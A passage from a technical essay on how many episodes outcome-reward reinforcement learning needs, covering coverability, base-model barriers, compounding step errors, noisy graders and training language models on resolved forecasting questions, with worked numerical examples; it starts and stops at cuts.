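A learner that collects its own data must also choose episodes that help it divide the credit. Researchers first solved this problem for rewards with a simple structure, in papers such as *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback* (2021), by Efroni, Merlis and Mannor, and *On the Theory of Reinforcement Learning with Once-per-Episode Feedback* (2021), by Chatterji and three others. Chen and colleagues say this earlier work focused mainly on linear rewards. If each pair of state and action has its own fixed average reward, for instance, the expected total is a linear function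 of how often each pair occurs. The learner can then estimate the separate rewards by regression, as a shopper could work out unit prices from enough receipts that list only quantities and totals.

Chen and colleagues removed the need for a linear structure. For a total reward between 0 and 1, their algorithm needs on the order of

C × d × H³/ε²

episodes, apart from logarithmic factors. Here C is the coverability of the problem, and d measures the size of the sets of reward and value estimates that the learner considers. This is about one factor of H more than the guarantee for a comparable algorithm with step rewards.

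The algorithm picks the most optimistic estimates that still fit its data reasonably well and derives a policy from them. It then runs H episodes, each time following the new policy up to a different step and finishing with a fixed reference policy. If two episodes switch policies one step apart, their expected totals can differ only because of what happens from the step where their policies differ onwards, which helps the algorithm assign credit to individual steps.

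The learner must also estimate step rewards and future values together. Chen and colleagues give a small example of what can go wrong otherwise. Under the true rule, the first step always pays 0.20, and the second pays 0.20 for action 1 and 0.19 for action 2. Under a rival rule, the first step pays nothing, and the second pays 0.38 for action 1 and 0.39 for action 2. As long as the learner takes action 2, the total is 0.39 under both rules.

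If the learner first settles on a best-fitting reward rule, it may therefore settle on the rival one. Under that rule, action 2 is better, so the learner never tries action 1 and loses 0.01 in every episode. Trying action 1 once would expose the mistake, because it would earn 0.40 and the rival rule predicts 0.38. Running more episodes doesn't correct the mistake, because the learner never takes the action that would reveal it.

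If the effects of actions are fully predictable, a simpler algorithm is enough. The reward at each step then equals the value of the current situation and action minus the value of the next situation, so a set of value estimates implies a total reward for each episode. The learner can compare these totals with the observed ones and doesn't need a separate list of reward rules. However, the number of episodes in the guarantee grows as H⁴ instead of H³.

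Sometimes the learner doesn't see even the total reward, only a person's judgment of which of two episodes went better. Chen and colleagues, Jia and colleagues, and Ren and Xie all extend their results to such comparisons, using a standard model in which the probability of preferring an episode depends on the difference between the two totals. The number of episodes grows with H much as before, but with an additional constant that depends on how sharply preferences respond to reward.

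In the analysis by Chen and colleagues, this constant is 4e^(2β)/β², where a higher β means sharper preferences. It is about 30 at β = 1 but rises to about 490 at β = 0.1, where preferences are close to coin flips, and to about 3,500 at β = 5. Very sharp preferences are a problem because they show which episode was better without showing by how much.

### What the equivalence requires

These guarantees are compatible with the exponential examples because they require the expected outcome to be a sum of step rewards and coverage to be good. A treatment that works only if every dose is right violates the first condition. One could restore the sum by including all earlier doses in the description of the situation and giving a reward of 1 at the last step if every dose was right. But then only about one episode in a million would contain the right final situation and dose, so the coverage ratio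 would rise from 2 to 1,048,576.

In the two-step problem, the outcome is a sum, but coverage is poor. Each direction leads to its own state, so coverability is as large as the number of directions, and the number of episodes required by Chen and colleagues' guarantee grows with it. A learner that sees the reward at each step avoids this growth because it can use the steady change in the second reward, which isn't visible in the total.

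The coverage condition is especially demanding for language models. If every token counts as a decision, the situation at each step is the whole text so far, and two different texts never lead to the same situation. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that coverage of individual choices then amounts to coverage of whole episodes. This largely removes their improvement over earlier analyses. The improvement is more useful in problems such as robotics, where a machine can reach the same position in many ways and its past movements no longer matter.

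Even when both conditions hold, a polynomial bound can still include large factors. At 20 steps, H³ is 8,000. This figure comes from an upper bound, so the true factor may be much smaller, but in the dosing chain with C = 2, a learner that sees only recovery needs about 400 times as many episodes as one that sees a grade for every step.

This weakens one conclusion that Jia and colleagues draw. They suggest that if process rewards work better than outcome rewards in experiments, the reason is probably a limitation of current algorithms rather than a statistical disadvantage of outcome rewards. Their theorem rules out an exponential disadvantage under its conditions. But experiments compare methods on a limited number of episodes, and a factor of 400, or even 20, could easily make process rewards work better even if both methods used the best possible algorithm.

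## Good behaviour that the learner rarely tries

The guarantees for long episodes depend on coverage. Without it, even an unlimited number of episodes may not be enough. In the inequality for options A and B, an option that the learner never tries contributes no evidence. A hospital that never operates on patients over 80 could have a million records and still not know whether the operation would help people that old. It could only assume that they would respond like younger patients.

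Training with GRPO has the same limitation. It compares answers only within a group, so a group in which every answer is wrong doesn't change the model. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, about 98% of 16-answer groups contain no correct answer.

### The combination lock

The treatment that works only if all 20 doses are right is an example of a combination lock. The learner chooses one of A actions at each of H steps, and only one of the A^H sequences opens the lock. The learner finds out at the end whether it opened. With four actions and 20 steps there are about 1.1 trillion sequences, so a learner that guesses at random needs that many episodes on average to find the right one.

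*Verification with Transfer* (Yueksel, 2026) gives an exact count for a checker that accepts or rejects only whole answers. If the answer consists of k bits and all possibilities are equally likely, a learner needs 2^k − 1 checks to be certain of finding it, because the last remaining possibility needs no check. After n checks, the probability of success is at most the combined probability of the n + 1 answers that were most likely at the start, since the learner can make one untested final guess. For the lock with 20 steps, a million checks give a chance of less than one in a million. But if the thousand most likely answers have a combined probability of 50%, 999 checks are enough for an even chance.

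The lock is much easier to open if the learner can see where its actions lead. If a wrong action leads to a visible dead end, the learner can repeat the steps it already knows and try a new action at the next one. It makes at most three mistakes per step, so it opens the lock within 61 episodes. A learner that ignores the dead ends and acts at random until it gets a reward still needs about a trillion episodes.

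### Concentrability and coverability

Two numbers describe how well data cover a problem. *Concentrability* applies to a fixed set of data. Let d(x, a) be the probability that a policy is in situation x and takes action a at a given step, and let μ(x, a) be the share of the data at that step with the same situation and action. Then

concentrability of μ = the largest value of d(x, a)/μ(x, a)

over all steps, all pairs of situation and action, and all policies under consideration.

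For example, suppose 90% of a clinic's patients have a mild form of a disease and 10% have a severe form. Its doctors gave a new drug to half of the mild cases but only 2% of the severe ones, so severe cases treated with the drug make up 0.2% of the records. Under a policy of always giving severe cases the drug, they would make up 10%. The concentrability is the ratio of the two, 50, because no other combination of severity and treatment has a higher ratio. If the doctors had never given the drug to a severe case, the concentrability would be infinite.

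In the same notation,

coverability = the smallest value of concentrability over all possible μ.

At the clinic it is 2. Choosing the drug by coin flip would give every combination a ratio of 2, and no other method does better, because one of the two drugs must go to at most half of the severe cases. The records are therefore much less informative than records from coin-flip assignment would be, and a clinic that can run its own trial doesn't have to rely on them.

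In the lock with visible dead ends, the learner at each step is either on the right path or off it and has four possible actions, which gives eight combinations. Data spread evenly over these combinations have a concentrability of 8, which is also the coverability, whether the lock has 20 steps or 200. If the learner sees only its own sequence of actions, every sequence is a separate situation, and the coverability for a 20-step lock is 4²⁰.

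Xie, Foster and colleagues (2022), in *The Role of Coverage in Online Reinforcement Learning*, proved that low coverability is enough for efficient exploration, even if the learner doesn't know which data would achieve it. Their guarantee is for a learner that sees a reward at every step. Converted to a number of episodes, it grows as

H² × coverability × ln F/ε²,

leaving out other logarithmic factors, where F is the number of candidate value estimates. The candidates also have to be consistent across steps, so that an estimate for one step always implies an estimate for the previous step that is on the list. The guarantee for outcome rewards by Chen and colleagues has H³ in place of H².

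Low coverability helps because the learner soon runs out of new situations. Each promising policy it tries leads either to new situations or to familiar ones, where its predictions are already fairly accurate. Coverability depends only on the number of underlying situations, even when the learner sees something more varied, such as the screen images in an Atari game, which has vastly more possible images than underlying situations.

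When learning from fixed data, it can be enough for the data to cover only the best policy, but Xie and colleagues show that this kind of coverage isn't enough for exploration. Following the best policy would produce such data for any problem, including a lock without visible dead ends, so the possibility of such data doesn't help a learner that has to find the policy first.

### What the base model contributes

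A language model that chose tokens at random from a vocabulary of 50,000 would produce a given ten-token answer about once in 10⁴⁷ attempts. Outcome training avoids this problem by starting from a base model that already writes sensible text. The number of episodes it needs therefore depends largely on how often the base model answers correctly.

Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, calculated how many episodes learning takes when correct answers are rarely tried, using a simplified model. An answer has H tokens, each chosen from A possibilities, and every prompt has exactly one correct answer. Each possible next token is described, in its context, by a fixed vector of numbers called features. The model scores the token by a weighted sum of its features, and tokens with higher scores are more probable. Training this *linear autoregressive model* means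 adjusting the weights, which corresponds to training only the last layer of a language model. Each feature vector has length at most 1. The problem has a *margin* of γ if some weight vector of length 1 scores every correct next token at least γ above all alternatives.

The grader always gives 1 to a correct answer and 0 to any other. Training changes the weights only after a correct answer, to make that answer more probable.

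If the base model gives the correct answer with probability α, and the trained model should be right with probability 1 − ε, about

(1/α + 1/ε)/γ²

graded answers are enough, leaving out logarithmic factors. The learner works through about 1/(γ²ε) prompts and answers each of them once with its current model. It gets only about 1/γ² of them wrong over the whole of training. For those prompts, it samples further answers, half of them from the base model and half at random, until it finds the correct one. That takes on the order of 1/α attempts each time.

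With γ = 0.1, ε = 0.05 and α = 0.01, the formula gives 12,000 graded answers, which rises to 100 million if α is one in a million. A learner that can grade only one answer per prompt needs about 1/(αγ²ε) graded answers, or 200,000 for α = 0.01, because it can't return to a prompt it has just failed.

### The base-model barrier

In practice α differs between prompts. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu describe this variation with the *likelihood quantile*. If we sort all prompts from lowest to highest by the probability that the base model answers them correctly, the likelihood quantile at ε is the probability a fraction ε of the way up the list.

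Suppose the base model answers 90% of prompts correctly at least a fifth of the time, another 7% once in 100 attempts, and the remaining 3% no more often than random typing would. At ε = 0.05 the likelihood quantile is 0.01, so reducing the error rate to 5% takes around 100 attempts for each prompt the learner has to correct. At ε = 0.02 it is A^−H, so the learner may have to find answers by brute force to reduce the error rate to 2%.

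Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu prove that, in the worst case, any method that learns from outcome rewards needs at least about 1/(γ²q) graded answers, where q is the likelihood quantile at its target error rate. They also prove that better pre-training can't remove this barrier in general. With fewer than about 1/(γ²ε) worked examples, no pre-training method can guarantee a likelihood quantile above A^−H at error rate ε. With many more examples than that, ordinary pre-training achieves an error rate of about ε, so outcome training has little left to improve.

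These are worst-case results. Training can do better if what a model learns on prompts it sometimes gets right carries over to the others. The results also concern the average error rate, so they don't rule out large gains on prompts where the base model already has some chance of success.

If the grader checks the answer after every token, the learner can find the correct answer one token at a time, as with the visible dead ends. The worst-case number of graded attempts falls from about (A^H + 1/ε)/γ² to (H × A + 1/ε)/γ². The base model then only has to give each correct next token a reasonable probability when the earlier tokens are correct, rather than produce whole correct answers.

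Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu tested this on an artificial task with prompts from 32 clusters and answers of 128 tokens, each with 32 possible values. After pre-training, the model's probability of answering correctly was below 10⁻¹² at the centres of four clusters. They then trained it for 4,000 steps with 1,024 answers per step. With outcome rewards, the probability stayed at practically zero for all four, and the overall error rate levelled off. With a reward for every token, the average probability for the four rose and the overall error rate kept falling.

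The failure with outcome rewards was predictable. About 512,000 of the 4.1 million answers would have been for prompts from those four clusters. At a success rate of 10⁻¹², the chance that any of them was correct is less than one in a million. The model could have improved on these clusters only by applying what it learned from the other 28, and it failed to do so.

### Generating answers and grading them

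The learner may need many attempts to produce a rare answer, but perhaps not all of them need a grade. *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi, 2025) counts generated answers and graded answers separately. It compares the base model with the best policy, meaning the one that best balances earning reward and staying close to the base model. It measures the base model's coverage by the largest ratio between the probability that the best policy gives an answer and the probability that the base model gives it. If the best policy gives some answer half the time and the base model gives it once in 2,000 attempts, the ratio for that answer is 1,000.

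They prove that any method with a reasonable number of grades must, in the worst case, generate at least about as many answers as the coverage ratio, up to a ceiling set by how far the policy may move from the base model. The number of grades can be much smaller than the number of answers. If d features describe each answer and the reward is a weighted sum of them, about d²/ε² grades can be enough regardless of coverage. But methods that simply grade whatever the current policy produces may need as many grades as the coverage ratio.

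Foster and colleagues' method, SpannerSampling, first generates many pairs of answers from the base model. It collects grades only for pairs that differ in a way the earlier grades don't cover. The number of features, d, limits how many such differences there can be, so the number of grades stays limited even if the method generates a huge number of answers. The method then estimates the weights, generates answers that seem good according to the estimate, and collects grades for some of them to correct it.

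This result is consistent with the base-model barrier because the two depend on different rewards. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, a wrong answer's grade helps the learner estimate the weights and so predict which answers would be better. If the reward is 1 for an exact match and 0 otherwise, nearly every wrong answer gets the same grade, and the learner finds out only that this one is wrong. The distinction matters for tasks such as treatment planning, where a model can draft a thousand plans in an hour but each observed outcome requires a patient.

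### Too little room to succeed

A model may also fail because it reaches the length limit before it reaches an answer. *A Relative-Budget Theory for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Wachi, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2026) defines the *relative budget* as the maximum length of an answer divided by the average length the base model needs to reach its first correct solution. If the limit is 2,000 tokens and the model needs 4,000 on average, the relative budget is 0.5.

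When the relative budget is far below 1, successes are rare and the number of answers needed for each improvement grows rapidly. Learning is most efficient when the budget is around 1. When it is well above 1, the model already succeeds most of the time, so each round of training improves it less.

One version of the theory treats a solution as a series of insights that the model reaches at random times. With five insights, the model finishes within the limit in 56% of attempts at a relative budget of 1, 0.37% at 0.2, and 0.017% at 0.1. In this range, Wachi and colleagues' formula makes the number of answers proportional to the success rate to the power −1.5, so reducing the relative budget from 0.2 to 0.1 multiplies the number of answers by about 100.

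Wachi and colleagues measured the variation in rewards for three small language models on mathematics problems. The variation was negligible for relative budgets below 0.8 and highest between about 1.5 and 1.8. They then trained two of the models with GRPO under different length limits. Accuracy after training was very low for small budgets, rose sharply near 1 and levelled off beyond about 1.5. If the same length limits applied during testing, some of the low scores may reflect answers that were cut off. The theory assumes a higher reward for earlier solutions, and they leave the ordinary case of a single right-or-wrong reward as an open problem.

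### How small errors add up

In a task that requires every step to be right, the probability of success is the product of the probabilities for each step. If each step is right 95% of the time, independently of the others, a task with 50 steps succeeds in 7.7% of attempts (0.95⁵⁰). At 80% per step, it succeeds about once in 70,000 attempts.

| Reliability per step | 20 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
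|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 82% | 61% | 37% |
| 95% | 36% | 7.7% | 1 in 170 |
| 90% | 12% | 1 in 190 | 1 in 38,000 |
| 80% | 1 in 87 | 1 in 70,000 | 1 in 4.9 billion |

A base model can therefore look competent at every step and still almost never complete the task. Raising its reliability per step from 80% to 90% makes success on a 50-step task about 360 times as frequent. Training is slow at first because there are hardly any successes to learn from. It then speeds up, because at 80% each additional percentage point of reliability nearly doubles the success rate.

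The table assumes that any mistake makes the whole attempt fail. Suppose instead that the model notices half of its mistakes and repeats those steps once, again with 80% reliability. Its effective reliability rises to 88%, and it completes all 50 steps in about one attempt in 600 instead of one in 70,000. Noticing and correcting mistakes can therefore matter more for outcome training than a few points of accuracy.

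### Rare and noisy at the same time

The lock and the base-model barrier assume a perfect grader, so a single success identifies the right behaviour. When luck affects the outcome, the learner must try the good behaviour many times. For a gap of 0.1, the two-option bound at δ = 0.05 was 530 episodes, or 265 tries of each option. If the good behaviour appears once in 1,000 episodes, 265 tries of it take about 265,000 episodes.

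This figure somewhat overstates the minimum. After so many episodes, the learner's estimate of its ordinary success rate is almost exact, which halves the number of tries needed to about 133, or 133,000 episodes. Being able to repeat any behaviour at will would not help much, because the learner would still have to find the good one among 1,000 options. The formula for many options gives about 141,000 episodes in that case.

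Rarity also makes grading errors more harmful, as it did for procedures C and D. Suppose a model answers correctly once in 1,000 attempts, and the grader accepts every correct answer but also 5% of wrong ones. Out of 100,000 answers, the grader accepts 100 correct and 4,995 wrong, so only about 2% of the rewarded answers are correct, even though the grader's informativeness is 0.95.

Whether the model can recover depends on whether the grader repeats the same errors. Suppose each round of training makes the model produce answers in the proportions in which they appeared among its rewarded answers. If the grader's errors are random each time, every round multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 20, so the share of correct answers rises from 0.1% to 2%, then to 29% and 89%. If the grader always accepts the same wrong answers, the first round raises the share to 2% and later rounds don't change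 it, because the grader already accepts everything the model produces.

In a judgment task with a gap of 0.1, progress is slow even if the grader records every outcome correctly. If good decisions succeed 60% of the time and ordinary ones 50%, each round multiplies the odds of a good decision by only 1.2. Good decisions take about 38 rounds to go from one in 1,000 to one in two. Progress is also unreliable with small batches. At the starting rate, 10,000 episodes contain about ten good decisions, and there is a 37% chance that five or fewer of those ten succeed, making the good behaviour look no better than the ordinary one.

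Most of the theory on base models does not cover the combination of rare good behaviour and noisy outcomes. Wachi and colleagues assume noiseless rewards, and Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu list noisy responses as an open question. Foster and colleagues allow random rewards, but they need few grades only because they assume the reward is a weighted sum of known features. Yueksel shows that a noisy checker is never better than an exact one, so the upper limit on success after n exact checks also holds for noisy checks, though actual success can be far below it.

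### Does training go beyond the base model?

Researchers disagree about whether outcome training gives language models new abilities or only makes them use existing ones more reliably. They usually test this with *pass@k*, the share of problems a model solves in at least one of k attempts. If training raises pass@1 but not pass@k for large k, the model has become more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally.

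*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern, and sometimes a decline in pass@k. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) attributes the decline to the loss of solutions that the base model found only occasionally. It tests a correction that keeps the trained model closer to the base model on selected problems. The correction preserves these solutions but doesn't add new ones.

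An example with two problems shows how both changes can happen at once. The base model solves the first problem in 10% of attempts and the second in 2%. After training, it solves the first in 90% and the second in 0.01%. Averaged over the two problems, the chance of success in a single attempt rises from 6% to 45%, while the chance of at least one success in 256 attempts falls from nearly 100% to 51%.

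Other results support the view that training mainly makes a model more likely to give good answers it could already produce. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu cite work by Karan and Du (2026) in which sampling that favours the base model's more probable answers matched or outperformed outcome training. They also compared Qwen3-8B with its base version on 500 mathematics problems. The likelihood of a correct answer was higher for the finished model at most quantiles, but it was zero for both models on the hardest problems. With only 64 answers per problem, though, a model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts would get none right 94% of the time.

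On the other side, Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu cite Wen and colleagues (2026), who argue that outcome rewards can genuinely improve a base model's reasoning. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) agrees that standard training cannot effectively get past the base model's limit, because the model never solves the problems that require new reasoning. It proposes getting past that limit with a curriculum, a chosen order of training problems. The arithmetic of long tasks makes this plausible. If easier problems raise a model's reliability per step from 80% to 90%, a 50-step problem that it solved once in 70,000 attempts is now solved often enough for ordinary training to work.

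Part of the disagreement is about where the base model's range ends. A language model normally gives every possible answer some probability, so "outside its range" means too rare to appear in the number of attempts tested. A problem that the base model solves once in a million attempts would almost certainly count as unsolvable in a test of 1,000 attempts. Ten million training attempts at the same problem would produce about ten successes, and a model that learned from them would appear to have gained a new ability. A fair test of whether training goes beyond the base model must give the base model about as many attempts at each problem as training used.

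## Extra information that lowers the count

Every episode count so far depends on what the learner sees after an episode. On the chain of 20 doses, for example, a grade for every dose cut the count from 40,000 episodes to 100. A learner can sometimes also use one outcome to score every possible answer, try two options under the same luck, or calculate how much luck contributed to a result and subtract it. The smaller counts don't contradict the lower bounds, which apply to a learner that sees a single noisy result for the one option it tried.

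### One outcome that scores every answer

Suppose an investor follows ten funds and each month puts a sum into one of them that is too small to affect any fund's return. The investor can look up what the other nine returned, so each month provides a result for all ten funds, which is called full-information feedback.

Under bandit feedback, the lower bound for finding one fund that is 0.05 better than nine others was 8,480 episodes at δ = 0.05. If the investor sees all ten results and the funds' luck is independent, each episode provides Δ²/(4σ²) = 0.0025 nats of evidence against the possibility that a particular rival is as good as the best fund. Since δ = 0.05 requires 2.65 nats, the bound falls to 2.65/0.0025 = 1,060 episodes, whether there are two funds or ten. The number of episodes sufficient to find the best fund still grows with the logarithm of the number of funds, because with more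 rivals, it is more likely that at least one has a lucky streak.

A forecast gets the same kind of feedback, as long as stating it doesn't change the event. Forecasters often use the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% for an event that happens scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09. The forecaster can use the same outcome to score any probability they didn't state. For example, 90% would have scored 0.01 and 20% would have scored 0.64.

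Choosing from a list of N candidate rules becomes cheaper too. Under bandit feedback, about 8K ln(2N/δ)/ε² episodes were enough for K options. With full information, every outcome tests every rule, and by another standard inequality (Hoeffding's)

2 ln(2N/δ)/ε²

outcomes are enough. For 1,000 rules and ε = δ = 0.05, this is about 8,500 outcomes, compared with 136,000 episodes for four options under bandit feedback. Removing K accounts for a factor of four, and the rest of the difference comes from a looser inequality in the bandit calculation.

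Squared error brings a further saving. If an event has true probability q, a forecast of p has an expected Brier score of

q(1 − q) + (p − q)².

The first term is luck, which no forecast can remove. The second is the *excess*, the cost of stating the wrong probability. Suppose a learner has seen n similar events and states the share of them that happened. Its expected excess is σ²/n, where σ² = q(1 − q). If the events fall into d unrelated groups of equal size, each group has only n/d outcomes and the excess is about

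σ² × d/n.

Roughly the same formula applies to a rule with d adjustable weights, if some setting of the weights gives the right probabilities. With σ² = 0.25 and 20 weights, the excess falls to 0.01 after 500 outcomes and to 0.001 after 5,000. Under a bound that scales with 1/ε², that tenfold reduction would take a hundred times as many outcomes instead of ten times as many.

However, the excess is the square of the error, so an excess of 0.01 corresponds to a typical error of 10 percentage points in the probability. If a decision depends on a small difference in probability, the inverse-square rule applies again. Reducing the typical error to η takes σ²/η² outcomes, which is 2,500 for an error of 1 percentage point near 50%.

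Full information also applies only to the forecast, not to the decision behind it. If a patient takes a drug, we can use the result to score every possible forecast of recovery with the drug but none of recovery without it, so finding out whether the drug helps is still a bandit problem.

Some forecasts change the event they predict. If depositors believe a prediction that their bank will fail, they can cause the failure by withdrawing their money. The outcome then can't show how a different forecast would have scored. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2025) lists such self-fulfilling predictions among the challenges for AI forecasting.

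### Training language models on resolved questions

Forecasting therefore suits outcome training, but it is still much noisier than mathematics or programming. Lee and colleagues point out that similar events are also sparse, and that a model can earn a good reward on a yes-or-no question without sound reasoning.

*Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (Turtel, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) showed that such training can work. They trained a model with 14 billion parameters on 10,000 questions from Polymarket, a prediction market where people bet on events and the prices serve as probabilities. The model saw each question with earlier news headlines, and its reward was the negative of its Brier score. On 1,265 later questions, the best of several training methods lowered the score from 0.215 to 0.199.

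They then added about 100,000 automatically generated questions and averaged seven forecasts for each test question. The score fell to 0.190, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.178 to 0.203. OpenAI's o1, a leading model at the time, scored 0.202, and the market prices scored 0.151. Training and averaging together closed about 40% of the original gap to the market. Averaging probably explains little of this, because a model trained by another method scored 0.192 and was listed without averaging.

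The model saw each question only once, because repeating questions led to severe overfitting. Unlike the random grading errors in the coding experiments, the luck in an outcome stays the same when a question is repeated, so repetition can't average it out.

Standard GRPO also made the model overconfident. With it, 39.3% of forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, compared with 7.9% for a version that didn't divide the scores in each group by their standard deviation. To see why the division matters, suppose an event has an 80% chance of happening and a group contains two forecasts, 80% and 100%. The 80% forecast has the better expected Brier score, 0.16 against 0.20, but the 100% forecast is closer to the outcome 80% of the time. After the division, the closer forecast in a group of two always gets +1 and the other gets −1, however large the difference between their scores. The model therefore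 learns to forecast 100%, and training on more questions would only reinforce the mistake.

*How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) compared five rewards without using this division. All five were *proper scoring rules*, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the probability it believes. The team trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open model with about 120 billion parameters, on 7,076 news questions and tested it on 965 others.

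| Reward used in training | Brier score on the test questions |
|---|---|
| No training | 0.186 |
| Brier | 0.165 |
| Logarithmic | 0.165 |
| Beta(2,8), which emphasises low probabilities | 0.168 |
| Spherical | 0.168 |
| Beta(8,8), which emphasises probabilities near 50% | 0.173 |

Training with the Brier reward lowered the model's Brier score by 0.021 (95% confidence interval 0.012 to 0.031). Because 28.5% of the test events happened, forecasting 28.5% every time would have scored 0.204. Training roughly doubled the model's advantage over that simple forecast, from 0.018 to 0.039.

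According to a statistical decomposition in the same study, more than half of this improvement came from less systematic bias, and most of the rest came from better use of information. This fits the formula σ² × d/n, because correcting a general tendency to overestimate takes only a few adjustable numbers, so a few thousand outcomes are plenty. Learning what each kind of evidence implies takes many more adjustable numbers, and therefore more outcomes.

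In *FutureWorld*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave three small models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, 500 new questions a day for eight days about events that hadn't happened yet. The models had to search the web before forecasting, and the system rewarded them the next day, after looking up the outcomes. Tested on a common set of 500 questions, the models generally became more accurate and better calibrated from day to day. A model is well calibrated if events it gives a 30% probability happen about 30% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities.

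Over five days, the system dropped 35.65% of the questions because it couldn't find their outcomes in time. At that rate, eight days provide only about 2,600 outcomes. It is not clear what the models learned from these outcomes, because their searches could include prediction markets. A model that learned to look up the market's probability would improve its score without improving its own judgment. Han and colleagues leave open how such sites affect the models' forecasts.

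*Forecast-Dojo* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collects 1,568 resolved Polymarket events and 18.8 million dated news articles. A model can research an event as if it were some earlier date and then get its score immediately. Being able to search the articles improved the forecasts of all 12 models tested on 230 later events, but the market prices were still more accurate than any model's forecasts.

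Their training experiment is weaker evidence for learning from outcomes, because the trained model imitated a larger model's research and forecasts. Training used transcripts on 1,028 events and lowered the model's Brier score from 0.924 to 0.749 (95% interval for the reduction: 0.139 to 0.214). These scores add up the squared errors over all possible answers to a question, so they are not comparable with the others. Giving every answer the same probability scores 0.771 on this scale, so the model went from much worse than this uninformed forecast to slightly better.

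### When resolved questions mislead

Old questions are convenient because their outcomes are known, but the answers can leak to the model. Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, distinguish between leaks in the material shown to a model, which can contain information from after the forecast date, and leaks from its original training, when it may have learned the outcome. Either kind can give a model a good score without forecasting. Lee and colleagues report that leaks and small samples led some early studies to overestimate language models' forecasting ability.

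Leaving out unresolved questions can also bias the outcomes. Suppose 30% of events happen, but the system fails to find an outcome for 20% of the events that happen and 42% of those that don't. It then loses about 35% of all questions, as *FutureWorld* did, and 37% of the remaining events happened. A model trained on them would learn to predict 37% instead of 30%, no matter how many questions it trained on. *FutureWorld* doesn't report whether outcomes were missing more often for events that didn't happen.

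Questions like "Will this happen before December?" carry a similar risk. If the event happens in March, the question resolves "yes" then, but it can't resolve "no" until December. A data set of questions resolved by June would therefore contain too many "yes" outcomes. In their 2025 experiment, Turtel and colleagues guarded against this by testing only on questions whose scheduled closing date had passed.

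### Seeing an improvement of 0.01

We can use the 2026 experiment by Turtel and colleagues to estimate how many resolved questions it would take to detect a true reduction of 0.01 in a model's Brier score from training. The 95% interval for the effect of the Brier reward was 0.0196 wide, which implies a standard error of 0.0050. With 965 questions, the difference between the two models' scores on a single question must have had a standard deviation of about 0.0050 × √965 = 0.155.

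For an 80% chance of detecting a true improvement of 0.01 at the usual 5% significance level, the standard sample-size formula gives

(2.8 × 0.155/0.01)² ≈ 1,900 questions.

With 930 questions, the chance is only about one in two. *FutureWorld* used a 500-question test, which has a margin of error of about 0.014 if the spread is similar.

These figures assume that both models answer the same questions. If each answered a different set, differences in question difficulty and the luck of the outcomes would add noise to the comparison. In the 2025 experiment, a single Brier score had a standard deviation of about 0.227, so detecting an improvement of 0.01 would take about 8,100 questions for each model, or 16,000 in total.

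Even a large test compares only two particular trained models. When Turtel and colleagues repeated training with the Brier reward using three random seeds, the scores ranged from 0.1635 to 0.1682. Changing the seed alone can therefore produce about half of a 0.01 difference. Showing that one training method is better than another by 0.01 takes several runs of each, as well as enough questions.

### Comparing options under the same luck

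Testing two forecasters on the same questions helps because a surprising outcome tends to hurt both of them. The same approach works for decisions. If the results of two options each have variance σ² and their correlation is ρ, the difference between them has variance

σ² + σ² − 2ρσ² = 2σ²(1 − ρ).

The lower bound for two Gaussian options shrinks by the same factor when the learner tries them in pairs:

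expected episodes ≥ (8σ²(1 − ρ)/Δ²) × kl(δ, 1 − δ).

A correlation of 0.9 between paired scores cuts the number of episodes needed tenfold. For a gap of 0.05, the bound falls from 2,120 episodes to 212, or 106 pairs. The two forecasting experiments suggest a correlation of about 0.77 between a model's scores before and after training, if single scores had the same spread in both.

With independent luck, option A beats option B in 27.5% of pairs and loses in 22.5%, so A's lead is small and many results conflict. Now suppose that the same luck affects both options, and that A succeeds whenever B does. Their results then have a correlation of 0.905 and differ in only 5% of pairs, always in A's favour. Five such differences in a row would be fairly convincing, since A would win all five only once in 32 times if each option were equally likely to win. Seeing five takes about 100 pairs, or 200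 episodes, which is close to the Gaussian bound.

The learner only has to be able to face the same situation twice, and it doesn't need to know the probabilities behind the luck. A computer simulation allows this if the program reuses its random numbers, and a card game allows it if two players receive the same deal in turn. An investor can test two strategies on the same historical prices if the trades would have been too small to move them. *Forecast-Dojo* can send any number of models back to the same date because their forecasts don't affect the news that follows.

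A patient can have an operation only once, and a negotiation can't be rerun because the other side remembers the first attempt. Matching similar patients partly substitutes for repeating the same case. It removes the luck that the patients share, such as the effect of their age, but not the luck specific to each patient. If matched patients' results have a correlation of 0.2, matching saves only a fifth of the episodes.

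Replaying only a few situations can introduce error, because the learner finds out which option is better in those situations rather than in general. Suppose the true difference between two strategies varies from one card deal to the next with a standard deviation of 0.3. With ten deals, the average difference has a standard error of 0.3/√10 = 0.095, even after a million replays of each deal. If the true average difference is 0.05, the worse strategy could easily look better.

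A replay can also be wrong about what a different decision would have caused. A record of a negotiation shows only how the other side reacted to the actual offer. The learner needs a model of the other side to estimate how it would have reacted to a higher offer, and errors in that model can favour one option. As with biased grading, more replays don't remove this error.

### Subtracting known luck

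If a learner can't repeat the luck, it may still be able to measure it. Suppose a result v depends partly on a random quantity w, such as the strength of a player's cards, and the learner knows that w averages ω. It can replace v with

v − c × (w − ω)

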